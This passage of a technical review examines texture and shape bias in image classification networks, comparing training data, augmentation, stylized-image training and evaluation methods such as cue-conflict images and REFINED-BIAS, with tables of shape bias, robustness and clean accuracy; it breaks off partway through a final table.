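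### Data, objective and architecture compared

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared how training data, training objective and architecture affect texture bias. They concluded that all three have an effect but that the statistics of the training data matter most.

To check whether CNNs have trouble learning shapes, one study first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set contained large letters made from small copies of another letter, so that the two cues differed only in size. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, which suggests that the preference for texture comes largely from training on ImageNet.

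#### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

Standard ImageNet training crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop can remove most of an object's outline but keep much of its texture, such as an animal's fur. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Colour distortion, blur and noise were much less costly. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above, always with ResNet-50:

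| Training | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
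| Stronger augmentation | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Colour distortion and blur together raised shape bias by 11.2 points without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. Most of the later increase in shape bias came with a loss of accuracy, and the last network is 5.5 points less accurate on these photographs than the first. After the noise step, shape bias rose by another 26 points, but accuracy on sketches hardly changed.

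The rise in shape bias reflects better shape recognition, because shape answers more than tripled. The share of answers that match neither cue barely changed, from 39.9% to 38.4%.

These results also set a high baseline for the architectural methods. Colour distortion alone added 5.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 1.5 for pAdaIN, and also slightly improved clean accuracy.

#### Smaller effects of objective and architecture

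Some objectives that do not use class labels also raised shape bias. In a separate comparison, shape bias was 21.9% for the supervised ResNet-50, 32.3% for a network trained to predict how an image was rotated, and 37.0% for SimCLR, a contrastive method. SimCLR's augmentation probably explains most of its advantage, because a supervised network trained with the same augmentation reached 40.4%, with a clean accuracy of 76.3%. Another objective, which matches altered copies of the same image, lowered shape bias to 14.4%.

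Architectural changes had mixed effects. The three CORnet networks, designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which combines information only from nearby positions, gave 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching CNN. Across 16 high-performing CNNs, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias.

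Hermann and colleagues also found that networks can contain shape information that they do not use. Using ResNet-50's features from just before the final average pooling, a linear classifier could identify the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images. Accuracy was lower with features from after the pooling. A change near the end of a network might therefore recover some shape information without new filters. This finding also makes the effect of Top-K on pretrained networks more believable.

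#### Whether later architectures change the conclusion

SagNets and pAdaIN do not really contradict the findings of Hermann and colleagues, because both use an ordinary CNN at test time and act during training like data augmentation applied to features instead of pixels. Top-K challenges those findings more strongly because it raises shape bias in pretrained networks with no change to the data, but how much it lowers clean accuracy on full ImageNet remains unclear.

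A more important qualification is that Hermann and colleagues tested only local attention, not the vision transformers that had a higher shape bias than CNNs of similar size in Naseer and colleagues' tests. Li, Li and colleagues also cite a transformer with 22 billion parameters and a nearly human shape bias, but it needed a huge amount of training data, so its shape bias can't be attributed to architecture alone.

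Burgert and colleagues offer a partial test by comparing ResNet-50 under two training recipes. On the 6 × 6 shuffled photographs, the modern recipe closed most of the gap to a vision transformer with more than three times as many parameters, bringing ResNet-50 within two points of it. On photographs with smoothed texture, the modern recipe raised the share of normal accuracy that ResNet-50 kept from 80% to 87%, closing over half the gap to ConvNeXt (91%) and the transformer (92%).

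Architecture still seems to matter. EfficientNet kept only 24% on the shuffled photographs and ConvMixer 44%, even though Burgert and colleagues used versions pretrained with modern recipes. They suggest that the networks' design or limited capacity may be responsible, but say that the effects of architecture and training have yet to be separated. The later results therefore support Hermann and colleagues' emphasis on training data for ImageNet CNNs, but make it harder to treat architecture as a minor factor in general.

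Changes inside the network can also add to the benefit of augmentation. Nuriel and colleagues added pAdaIN to AugMix, a strong augmentation method, when training a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-100. This lowered the error on corrupted images from 34.4% to 31.6% and on clean images from 21.0% to 17.3%.

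## Whether the gains come from reduced texture reliance

Permuted AdaIN made ResNet-50 more accurate on sketches and corrupted images but hardly changed its shape bias. Better accuracy on unusual images is therefore weak evidence that a network depends less on texture.

Burgert and colleagues distinguish between a network's preference when cues conflict and its reliance on a cue, measured when that cue is missing. This distinction leaves out cause, which is whether the network handles corrupted or unusual images better because its preference or reliance changed. Papers in this field often conflate the three, but any of them can change without the others, and each needs its own test.

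### Problems with cue-conflict images

Cue-conflict images are the standard test of preference for shape or texture. In March 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that these images are unreliable, partly because style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly. The researchers compared networks' accuracy on each class of cue-conflict image with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape in cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so it seems to reflect contours more than the object's overall outline. Accuracy on the transferred texture also correlated with accuracy on these shape images, which suggests that style transfer carries over some shape information with the texture.

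One cue can also hide the other. In one image, elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognizable, and in another, clock texture hides a bear. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. People's strong preference for shape in the 2018 experiment may therefore be partly due to textures they couldn't identify.

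The usual scoring procedure considers only the 16 categories in the test, so if a network's top answers are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit isn't on the list, its answer counts as cat. For an ordinary ResNet-50 this makes little difference to the ratio, which is 17.8% over all 1,000 labels and 22.2% over the restricted list. A bigger weakness is that the ratio doesn't show how often the network recognizes either cue.

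### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows the network one cue at a time. Its 6,000 images cover 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass and clock, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry and brain coral. To make a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. People named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87%.

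The score uses the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels:

Shape-Sens = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

N is the number of shape images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct label for image i. If the correct label ranks first, second and tenth on three images, Shape-Sens is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Texture-Sens is the same calculation on the texture images. The shape preference is Shape-Sens / (Shape-Sens + Texture-Sens).

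The scores make sense for BagNets. The version with 9 × 9 windows, which can't detect an outline, scores 0.05 on shape and 0.72 on texture.

Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with 31 others that differed only in training. These are averages of their published scores for each network, with the cue-conflict figures over the restricted list:

| Training | Networks | Cue-conflict shape bias (%) | Shape-Sens | Texture-Sens | REFINED-BIAS shape preference (%) |
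|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50 |
| Stylized or shape-texture images | 3 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 57 |
| Contrastive learning | 3 | 24 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 57 |
| Texture distortion, such as AugMix | 5 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 56 |
| Mixed or masked images, such as CutMix | 8 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 55 |
| Adversarial training | 12 | 52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 50 |

On REFINED-BIAS, every strategy except adversarial training produced a statistically significant shift towards shape. On cue-conflict images, only texture distortion and adversarial training did so, while mixed images produced a significant shift towards texture and the other two strategies had no significant effect.

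The two measures differ most strikingly for adversarial training. The network trained against the largest perturbations had a shape bias of 74% on cue-conflict images, but its Shape-Sens was 0.43, well below the ordinary network's 0.56. It evidently favors shape when the cues conflict without being good at recognizing shapes. Mixed images, by contrast, greatly improved recognition of both cues but slightly lowered the cue-conflict shape bias.

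The disagreement about stylized images is smaller than the significance tests suggest. Geirhos and colleagues trained two of the three networks in that group on ordinary and stylized images together, then trained one of them further on ordinary images. The third is the shape-texture network from Li and colleagues. All three scored above the ordinary network on both cue-conflict images and REFINED-BIAS, by an average of 8 and 7 points respectively. The REFINED-BIAS result is significant because the three networks' scores vary less there, not because the shift is larger.

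For the shape-texture network, Shape-Sens rose from 0.56 to 0.68 and Texture-Sens fell from 0.57 to 0.55. These changes agree with the network's earlier results on sketches and materials.

REFINED-BIAS has a serious limitation as a test of preference, because none of its images put shape and texture in conflict. A network could recognize every shape and every texture, score 50%, and still follow the texture whenever the two conflicted. The ratio compares two abilities, measured on different categories, although Kim and colleagues say that it still measures preference. It can also shift towards shape when texture recognition gets worse. The contrastive method SimCLR raised Shape-Sens by only 0.02 and lowered Texture-Sens by 0.14, so most of its shift came from the loss of texture recognition.

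The validation is also partly circular. Kim and colleagues decided in advance which strategies ought to increase shape preference and judged each test by whether its results matched those expectations. When they repeated the analysis with categories that lack a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected shifts was significant, but adversarial training had a significant effect (p = 0.006). They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it could equally mean that the results don't extend to ordinary ones.

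### Removing shape, texture or colour

In a study published in September 2025, Burgert and colleagues tested reliance on shape, texture and colour separately, using 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. Each photograph had five versions: the original, one shuffled on a 3 × 3 grid, one shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid, one with its texture smoothed away, and one in greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each person saw only one version of a photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from a grid of category names or clicked "not clear". The researchers gave the same images to 12 networks and counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a total probability above 0.5. The table shows the percentage of normal accuracy that people and three of the networks kept:

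| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, came closest to people. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid than with smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues reject the claim that ImageNet-trained CNNs are inherently biased towards texture.

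They also have three objections to the 2018 experiment. First, the transferred textures carried colour and pieces of contour. Second, the textures covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class filled more of the image. Third, people answered by clicking icons that looked like silhouettes, which could have made them more likely to choose by shape.

The suppression test's main weakness is that it removes much more shape than texture. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each feature remained after each change, on scales where the original image scores 1. Smoothing left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left all of the texture and 0.18 of the shape. A network would probably lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it relied equally on both cues. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce a feature without eliminating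 it, but the comparison between 80% and 28% depends on how much of each feature they removed.

Texture also matters more on the full ImageNet task than on these 16 categories. Across all 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its above-chance accuracy after smoothing and 24% after 6 × 6 shuffling. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of classes. The exceptions make sense, since zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls were unusually easy to recognize from shuffled pieces. Alligators and Chesapeake Bay retrievers were among the classes that lost the most accuracy after smoothing.

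The features a network relies on also vary with the subject matter of its training images. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when images were smoothed than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. These networks had the same design and training procedure, so the differences come from the data.

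### In defence of cue-conflict testing

The best reply to Burgert and colleagues is that cue-conflict images measure preference, and a network can rely little on texture and still strongly prefer it. For example, a network might classify by texture and use the outline only when the texture is uninformative. Smoothing away the texture would not lower this network's accuracy, because it would then use the outline, but it would label every elephant-skinned cat an elephant. The suppression test would correctly show no texture reliance, and the cue-conflict test would correctly show a complete texture preference.

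Real CNNs seem to behave a little like this. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues froze all the filters of a ResNet-18 trained only on ordinary photographs, then trained the scales and shifts in its normalization layers on stylized images. The number of images it classified by shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400 cue-conflict images, and the number it classified by texture fell from 39 to 13 out of the 100 images whose texture came from one of its classes. The network already had the filters to recognize many more shapes, but they had carried little weight.

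The objections to the 2018 design also matter less when researchers compare two networks than when they compare networks with people. The icons affected only the human participants. The background texture affects every network, so it could exaggerate their texture bias without explaining why one training method produces more shape answers than another.

Burgert and colleagues' title, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, is therefore too strong if "biased" means that a network follows texture when shape and texture conflict. Their results are better evidence against the common inference that such a network needs texture to classify images.

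The suppression test also has problems when used to compare training methods. When Kim and colleagues used it to calculate a preference score, the three networks trained on stylized or shape-texture images shifted significantly towards texture (p = 0.025). This is hard to reconcile with those networks' gains on sketches and cue-conflict images, so drops in accuracy may be an unreliable way to rank methods.

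### The edge-map control

Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylized images increased both shape bias and robustness to image corruptions. Many later papers assumed that the increase in shape bias caused the increase in robustness. But stylized training also exposes a network to a wide variety of colours and surfaces, which could improve robustness regardless of any change in shape bias.

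Mummadi and colleagues separated these explanations with edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an image's contours made by an edge-detection network. Edge maps encourage a network to learn shape but have none of the variety of stylized images. The researchers trained each ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, first on one kind of altered image and then on those images together with ordinary photographs. One network trained on stylized edge maps, and another on a half-and-half blend of photographs and stylized edge maps.

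All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results. The shape bias column follows from the published counts on 100 cue-conflict images:

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
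| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and raised the shape bias from 22% to 75%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by 2.7 points. The blended images gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the smallest increase in shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as strong data augmentation and that the higher shape bias is only a by-product.

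They describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It is by number of shape answers and by accuracy on shuffled patches, but not by the usual ratio, which is 75% for the edge-map network and 94% for the stylized one. The difference matters because someone could argue that networks become robust by ignoring texture rather than by recognizing shape. The blended-image network is better evidence against this argument, because it gave 13 texture answers to the stylized network's 2 and was still slightly more robust.

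Another step also encouraged the edge-map network to use shape. It replaced the channel means and standard deviations of ordinary photographs with random numbers as they passed through the network, much as SagNets replace them with mixtures from other images. This should have favoured the hypothesis that shape bias improves robustness, but robustness still didn't improve.

In an even simpler control, two other CNNs trained first on edge maps and then only on ordinary photographs. DenseNet-121's shape answers rose from 55 to 164 out of 400, while its accuracy on corrupted images went from 62.7% to 62.4%. MobileNetV2's shape answers rose from 90 to 148, and its accuracy on corrupted images went from 56.5% to 56.6%. Shape bias is probably not a major cause of robustness if it can triple while accuracy on corrupted images barely changes.

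The main finding also held for ResNet-50 and on 200 classes. In the 200-class test, training on edge maps and then stylized photographs gave more shape answers than training on stylized photographs alone (337 against 273, out of 880) but lower accuracy on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%).

The experiment may have tested a fragile kind of shape recognition, because a network trained on edge maps learns to use thin lines, which some corruptions damage badly. The results for individual corruptions partly fit this explanation. The edge-map network did better than the ordinary one under speckle noise (67.8% against 61.3%) but worse under frost (61.0% against 66.6%) and pixelation (70.9% against 78.5%). A network that recognized overall form might do better. The experiment shows that increasing shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust, but some shape features could still help with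 some corruptions.

### Corruptions that favour texture

The type of corruption makes a large difference. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained two ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 classes of manufactured objects. They replaced half of the training images with edge drawings or maps of self-information (the measure that Informative Dropout uses) for the shape-biased network, and with shuffled patches for the texture-biased one.

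| Corruption | Shape-biased (accuracy, %) | Texture-biased (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 45.6 | 41.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 |
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 |

The shape-biased network was more accurate on ten corruptions. The texture-biased network was more accurate on elastic distortion and all four kinds of blur, although its lead on defocus blur was too small to mean much. Qiu and colleagues explain that blurring and bending an image damage its shape more than its texture. Informative Dropout shows the same pattern, with better results on noise and worse results on blur.

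They found a similar split with AugMix. A colour version used only operations that change colours and tones, and a spatial version used only operations that move or bend the image. The spatial version was more accurate on every kind of blur and on elastic distortion. But training on sheared and shifted images also gives a network direct practice with distortion, so its advantage need not come from using texture. The full AugMix, with both kinds of operation, had the best average at 61.5%, compared with 58.1% for the colour version and 55.4% for the spatial version.

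Whether shape or texture is more useful also depends on the class. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on either shape or texture alone. For animals, the texture-trained networks were more accurate on both clean images (74% against 69%) and corrupted ones (28% against 25%). For manufactured objects, the shape-trained networks were more accurate on both clean images (71% against 62%) and corrupted ones (34% against 19%). A method that reduces texture reliance could therefore improve accuracy on manufactured objects and lower it on animals, and its average result would depend on how many of each the test contains.

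### Corruption error after training on stylized images

Naseer and colleagues compared the mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet and on SIN alone. The table adds their clean accuracy:

| Network | mCE, ordinary | mCE, SIN | Clean accuracy, ordinary (%) | Clean accuracy, SIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 60.2 |
| DeiT-S | 54.6 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 52.5 |
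| DeiT-T | 71.1 | 94.4 | 72.2 | 40.5 |

They conclude that training for a higher shape bias makes both CNNs and transformers more vulnerable to corruptions. For ResNet-50 this is misleading, because a network that makes more errors on clean images also gets a higher mCE. The SIN-trained ResNet-50 is 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean photographs, yet its mCE is only 0.6 higher, so corruption must lower its accuracy by much less.

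The transformer pairs don't isolate the effect of stylized images, because only the ordinary DeiTs were trained with heavy data augmentation. Augmentation alone can greatly improve mCE. In the same comparison, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's score from 76.7 to 65.3. The 29-point gap between the two versions of DeiT-S could come from the stylized images, the missing augmentation or both. A DeiT-S trained on ordinary photographs without augmentation would help separate the two effects, but Naseer and colleagues did not include one.

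More recent work has mostly found again that shape bias and robustness rise together, without separating the two. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) trained segmentation networks on street scenes and other photographs in which random areas were stylized. Shape bias and resistance to corruption both increased, in a CNN and in a transformer, and they increased more when the stylization covered the whole image. This shows that the two also rise together outside classification. But the same stylized images produced both changes, and Hamscher and colleagues cite the edge-map result as a case where shape bias rose alone.

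Comparisons across many networks don't support a simple causal explanation either. Gavrikov and Keuper studied 48 ResNet-50s and found that no single bias they tested could explain how well networks generalize, and that most of the correlations in earlier work had many outliers.

### Controls for a new method

The most basic control is the same network trained without the new method, using the same images, augmentation, training time and starting weights. Several methods in the earlier sections lack this control, including patch-wise adversarial regularization on ImageNet-Sketch and the Texture-Penalized Prototype Network. Each network also needs several training runs, because many of the reported gains are only a point or two.

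To support a claim about preference, researchers should report how many answers match the shape, the texture or neither, preferably over the full label list. All three counts are needed because texture answers can fall without an equal rise in shape answers. In the prototype network, most of the lost texture answers became answers that matched neither cue. The cue-conflict images should also be made with a stylizer that the method did not use in training.

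To support a claim about texture reliance, a study needs to measure accuracy on images smoothed at several strengths to remove texture, and compare the results with those of people or an ordinary network. It also needs to test texture recognition separately, for example with the texture images in REFINED-BIAS or photographs of materials. Without this second test, a network that has only become worse at recognizing textures can be mistaken for one that has learned to use shape.

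The claim that shape bias causes the gains is the hardest to support, because it needs at least two more networks. One should reach a similar shape bias by another route, such as pretraining on edge maps, which is easy to do. The other should be trained on images that are as varied as the new method's but don't favour shape. If only the first network is as robust as the new method, shape bias is a plausible explanation. If only the second is, the method is probably working as data augmentation. Researchers should also subtract the network's error on clean images and report each corruption separately, since an average can hide a gain on noise and a loss on blur.

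## Clean accuracy compared with style-transfer training

Training with Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points or raises it by 0.6, depending on how the stylized images are used. Whether other methods keep clean accuracy better therefore depends on which version of SIN training they are compared with.

### Three ways to train with stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s with SIN:

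1. The SIN-only network trained on stylized images for 60 epochs.
2. The joint network trained for 45 epochs on SIN and ImageNet together, as one dataset of twice the usual size.
3. The fine-tuned network started from the joint network's weights and trained for another 60 epochs on ImageNet alone, with a tenth of the initial learning rate.

All the networks started from ImageNet-pretrained weights because this gave better results. Even the network then trained only on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) had therefore already learned to use ordinary textures, and its low accuracy on photographs is partly due to forgetting what it had learned.

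The 2018 paper reports shape bias only for the ordinary and SIN-only networks. Kim and colleagues later measured it for the other two, along with Shape-Sens, their score for recognizing shapes shown without texture. The accuracies on stylized images and sketches come from Gavrikov and Keuper.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Shape bias (%) | Shape-Sens | Stylized images (accuracy, %) | ImageNet-Sketch (accuracy, %) | mCE |
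|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | 22 | 0.56 | 37.1 | 24.1 | 76.7 |
| SIN only | 60.18 | 81 | – | 90.9 | 30.1 | 77.3 |
| Joint | 74.59 | 37 | 0.73 | 91.0 | 29.7 | 69.3 |
| Joint, then fine-tuned | 76.72 | 23 | 0.68 | 45.0 | 26.9 | 73.8 |

### What fine-tuning removed

Fine-tuning restored the lost accuracy and removed nearly all of the added shape bias. The joint network's shape bias was 14 points above the ordinary network's, but after fine-tuning the gap was less than one point. Scoring over all 1,000 labels gives a similar result, with 17.8% for the ordinary network, 37.2% for the joint one and 19.9% after fine-tuning.

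This is consistent with an earlier measurement by Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They tested a network that they describe as trained on SIN alone and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its shape bias was 20.3%, slightly below the 22.2% of their ordinary ResNet-50.

The only stylized network that beat ordinary training on clean photographs was the fine-tuned one, and its shape bias had hardly increased. This is a problem for the claim in the 2018 paper's title that increasing shape bias improves accuracy. The object detection results raise the same problem. On PASCAL VOC, the detection score was 70.7 with the ordinary network as backbone, 74.0 with the joint network and 75.1 with the fine-tuned one. The SIN-only network, which had by far the highest shape bias, scored 70.6, although Geirhos and colleagues suggest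 that shape-based features help to place boxes around objects.

After fine-tuning, the network kept nearly three quarters of the gain in Shape-Sens and half of the gain on sketches that came from training on stylized images. It can evidently recognize more shapes than an ordinary network, but it follows texture about as often when shape and texture conflict.

It's less certain that accuracy recovered because the shape bias fell. The 60 extra epochs on photographs could have caused both changes separately. Batch normalization could also explain part of the recovery, since the joint network's averages mix photographs with stylized images, while fine-tuning recomputes them from photographs alone. This could be tested with little compute by recomputing the joint network's averages from photographs alone, without changing its weights, and measuring its accuracy and shape bias again.

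### How the comparator decides the answer

When Li and colleagues compared shape-texture training with earlier methods, the only network they included from the 2018 study was the one trained solely on SIN. Their ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy, 16.7 points above that network but only 2.3 points above the study's joint network and 0.2 above its fine-tuned one.

The 0.2-point lead of shape-texture training disappears when each network is compared with its own baseline. Shape-texture training raised accuracy by 0.5 points, from 76.4% to 76.9%, and stylized training with fine-tuning raised it by 0.59 points, from 76.13% to 76.72%. Kalischek and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs of the same method, so the two gains are indistinguishable.

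Neither gain is clearly due to the stylized images alone. The fine-tuned network had much more training than its baseline, and Geirhos and colleagues did not train an ordinary network for equally long. Li and colleagues ran such a control for their own method, and doubling the training length did not improve ResNet-50's accuracy. Extra training is therefore a less likely explanation for the 2018 gain too, although restarting from trained weights with a fresh learning-rate schedule is not quite the same as training for longer.

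Li and colleagues also say that, of the methods they compared, only theirs improved on ordinary training in every test. The fine-tuned SIN network might well have matched this if they had included it. Gavrikov and Keuper found that it beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on all ten test sets, though they did not use the same adversarial attack as Li and colleagues. The ImageNet-A result means little, because that test set was designed so that the ordinary network gets almost none of the photographs right.

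Shape-texture training has a better claim to an advantage on unusual images. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every network through the same test pipeline, which removes one common source of error:

| Test (accuracy, %) | Ordinary | SIN and ImageNet, then fine-tuned | Shape and texture labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 41.1 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 38.9 | 40.8 |
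| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1 | 26.9 | 28.4 |
| Stylized images | 37.1 | 45.0 | 56.0 |
| Weak iterative attack | 18.4 | 21.2 | 26.0 |

The shape-texture network keeps more of the benefits of stylized training at nearly the same clean accuracy, probably because it trains on photographs and mixed images together until the end, with separate normalization statistics, and so has no final stage in which to forget the mixed images. But it is still a style-transfer method, so the comparison is between two ways of using stylized images and does not show that label methods work better than data methods.

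A network trained on the same mixed images but with only shape labels had similar results. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, it had 76.2% clean accuracy and a shape bias of 28%, compared with a shape bias of 26% for the network trained with both labels.

### Results for all the methods

The first table covers the full 1,000-class ImageNet task. Shape bias is in percent, and an arrow separates the baseline from the result. For Informative Dropout, the last column gives accuracy on cue-conflict images because Kalischek and colleagues did not publish a shape bias.

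| Method | Network | Own baseline (%) | With the method (%) | Difference | Shape measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIN only | ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 60.18 | −15.95 | 22 → 81 |
| SIN and ImageNet jointly | ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 74.59 | −1.54 | 22 → 37 |
| Joint, then fine-tuned | ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 76.72 | +0.59 | 22 → 23 |
| Shape and texture labels | ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 76.9 | +0.5 | 21 → 26 |
| Permuted AdaIN | ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 77.7 | +0.6 | Nearly unchanged |
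| Informative Dropout | ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 73.3 | −0.5 | Accuracy 22.2 → 22.8 |
| Edge-map teacher | ResNet-34 | 73.9 | 71.1 | −2.8 | 21 → 27 |
| Event-camera teacher | ResNet-34 | 73.9 | 69.7 | −4.2 | 21 → 38 |
| SIN-trained teacher, class token | DeiT-T | 72.2 | 71.8 | −0.4 | 35 after |
| SIN-trained teacher, class token | DeiT-S | 79.8 | 75.3 | −4.5 | 39 after |
| SIN-trained teacher, shape token | DeiT-S | 79.8 | 67.7 | −12.1 | 47 after |

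Every method in the table loses less accuracy than training on SIN alone, but none is clearly more accurate than joint training followed by fine-tuning. Permuted AdaIN matches that approach's accuracy gain without stylized images, but both leave the shape bias almost unchanged.

Each method's difference from its own baseline is more informative than its final accuracy, because the ResNet-50 baselines range from 73.8% to 77.1%, a spread several times larger than any gain for this network. Permuted AdaIN has the highest ResNet-50 result in the table, 77.7%, mainly because its baseline was the highest.

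Better training recipes improve accuracy much more than any of these methods, so they are the better choice for a user who cares only about ordinary photographs. One recent recipe in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 80.3%, about four points above the original, and the resulting model had a shape bias of only 17%.

HEX, patch-wise adversarial regularization, SagNets and the Texture-Penalized Prototype Network are missing from the table because their papers give no clean accuracy for full ImageNet. The second table collects results on smaller or easier tasks:

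| Method | Dataset | Network | Own baseline (%) | With the method (%) | Difference | Shape measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative Dropout | PACS photographs | ResNet-18 | 99.88 | 99.82 | −0.06 | Accuracy on 4 × 4 shuffle 93 → 80 |
| Informative Dropout | Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 | 82.98 | 83.14 | +0.16 | – |
| Frequency loss | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.82 | 84.23 | −0.59 | – |
| Contrastive loss | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.82 | 86.19 | +1.37 | – |
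| Permuted AdaIN | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 77.8 | +1.7 | – |
| Texture-Penalized Prototype Network | Ten ImageNet classes | ResNet-50 | 99.06 | 98.16 | −0.90 | Shape bias 26 → 50 |
| Top-K activations | Ten ImageNet classes, subset 1 | ResNet-18 | 87.8 | 89.4 | +1.6 | Accuracy on stylized images 49 → 55 |
| Top-K activations | Ten ImageNet classes, subset 2 | ResNet-18 | 81.3 | 83.4 | +2.1 | Accuracy on stylized images 52 → 60 |
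| Explicit language guidance | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | 71.46 | 80.56 | +9.10 | – |
| Dilated pooling | Traffic signs | ResNeXt-50 | 84.7 | 86.4 | +1.7 | – |
| Dilated pooling | Dog breeds | ResNeXt-50 | 71.5 | 58.7 | −12.8 | – |

These results look better on average, but they are weak evidence about ImageNet because the training sets are smaller and the classes are mostly easier to tell apart. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) illustrates how easily gains appear at this scale. A training method called DiSTinguish raised accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 90.2% to 93.2%, and accuracy on stylized versions of them from 54.4% to as much as 71.6%.

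### How much accuracy each point of shape bias costs

On full ImageNet, the methods that keep clean accuracy barely change shape bias, and larger changes come with a loss of accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that clean accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose across their 48 ResNet-50s. They ask whether a strongly shape-biased network can do well on ImageNet without extra data.

One way to compare methods is to divide the accuracy lost by the shape bias gained. The DeiT figures come from Naseer and colleagues, and the figures for the event-camera teacher come from *The Shape of Events*.

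| Change | Accuracy lost (points) | Shape bias gained (points) | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: ordinary to joint training | 1.5 | 14 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50: joint training to SIN only | 14.4 | 44 | 0.32 |
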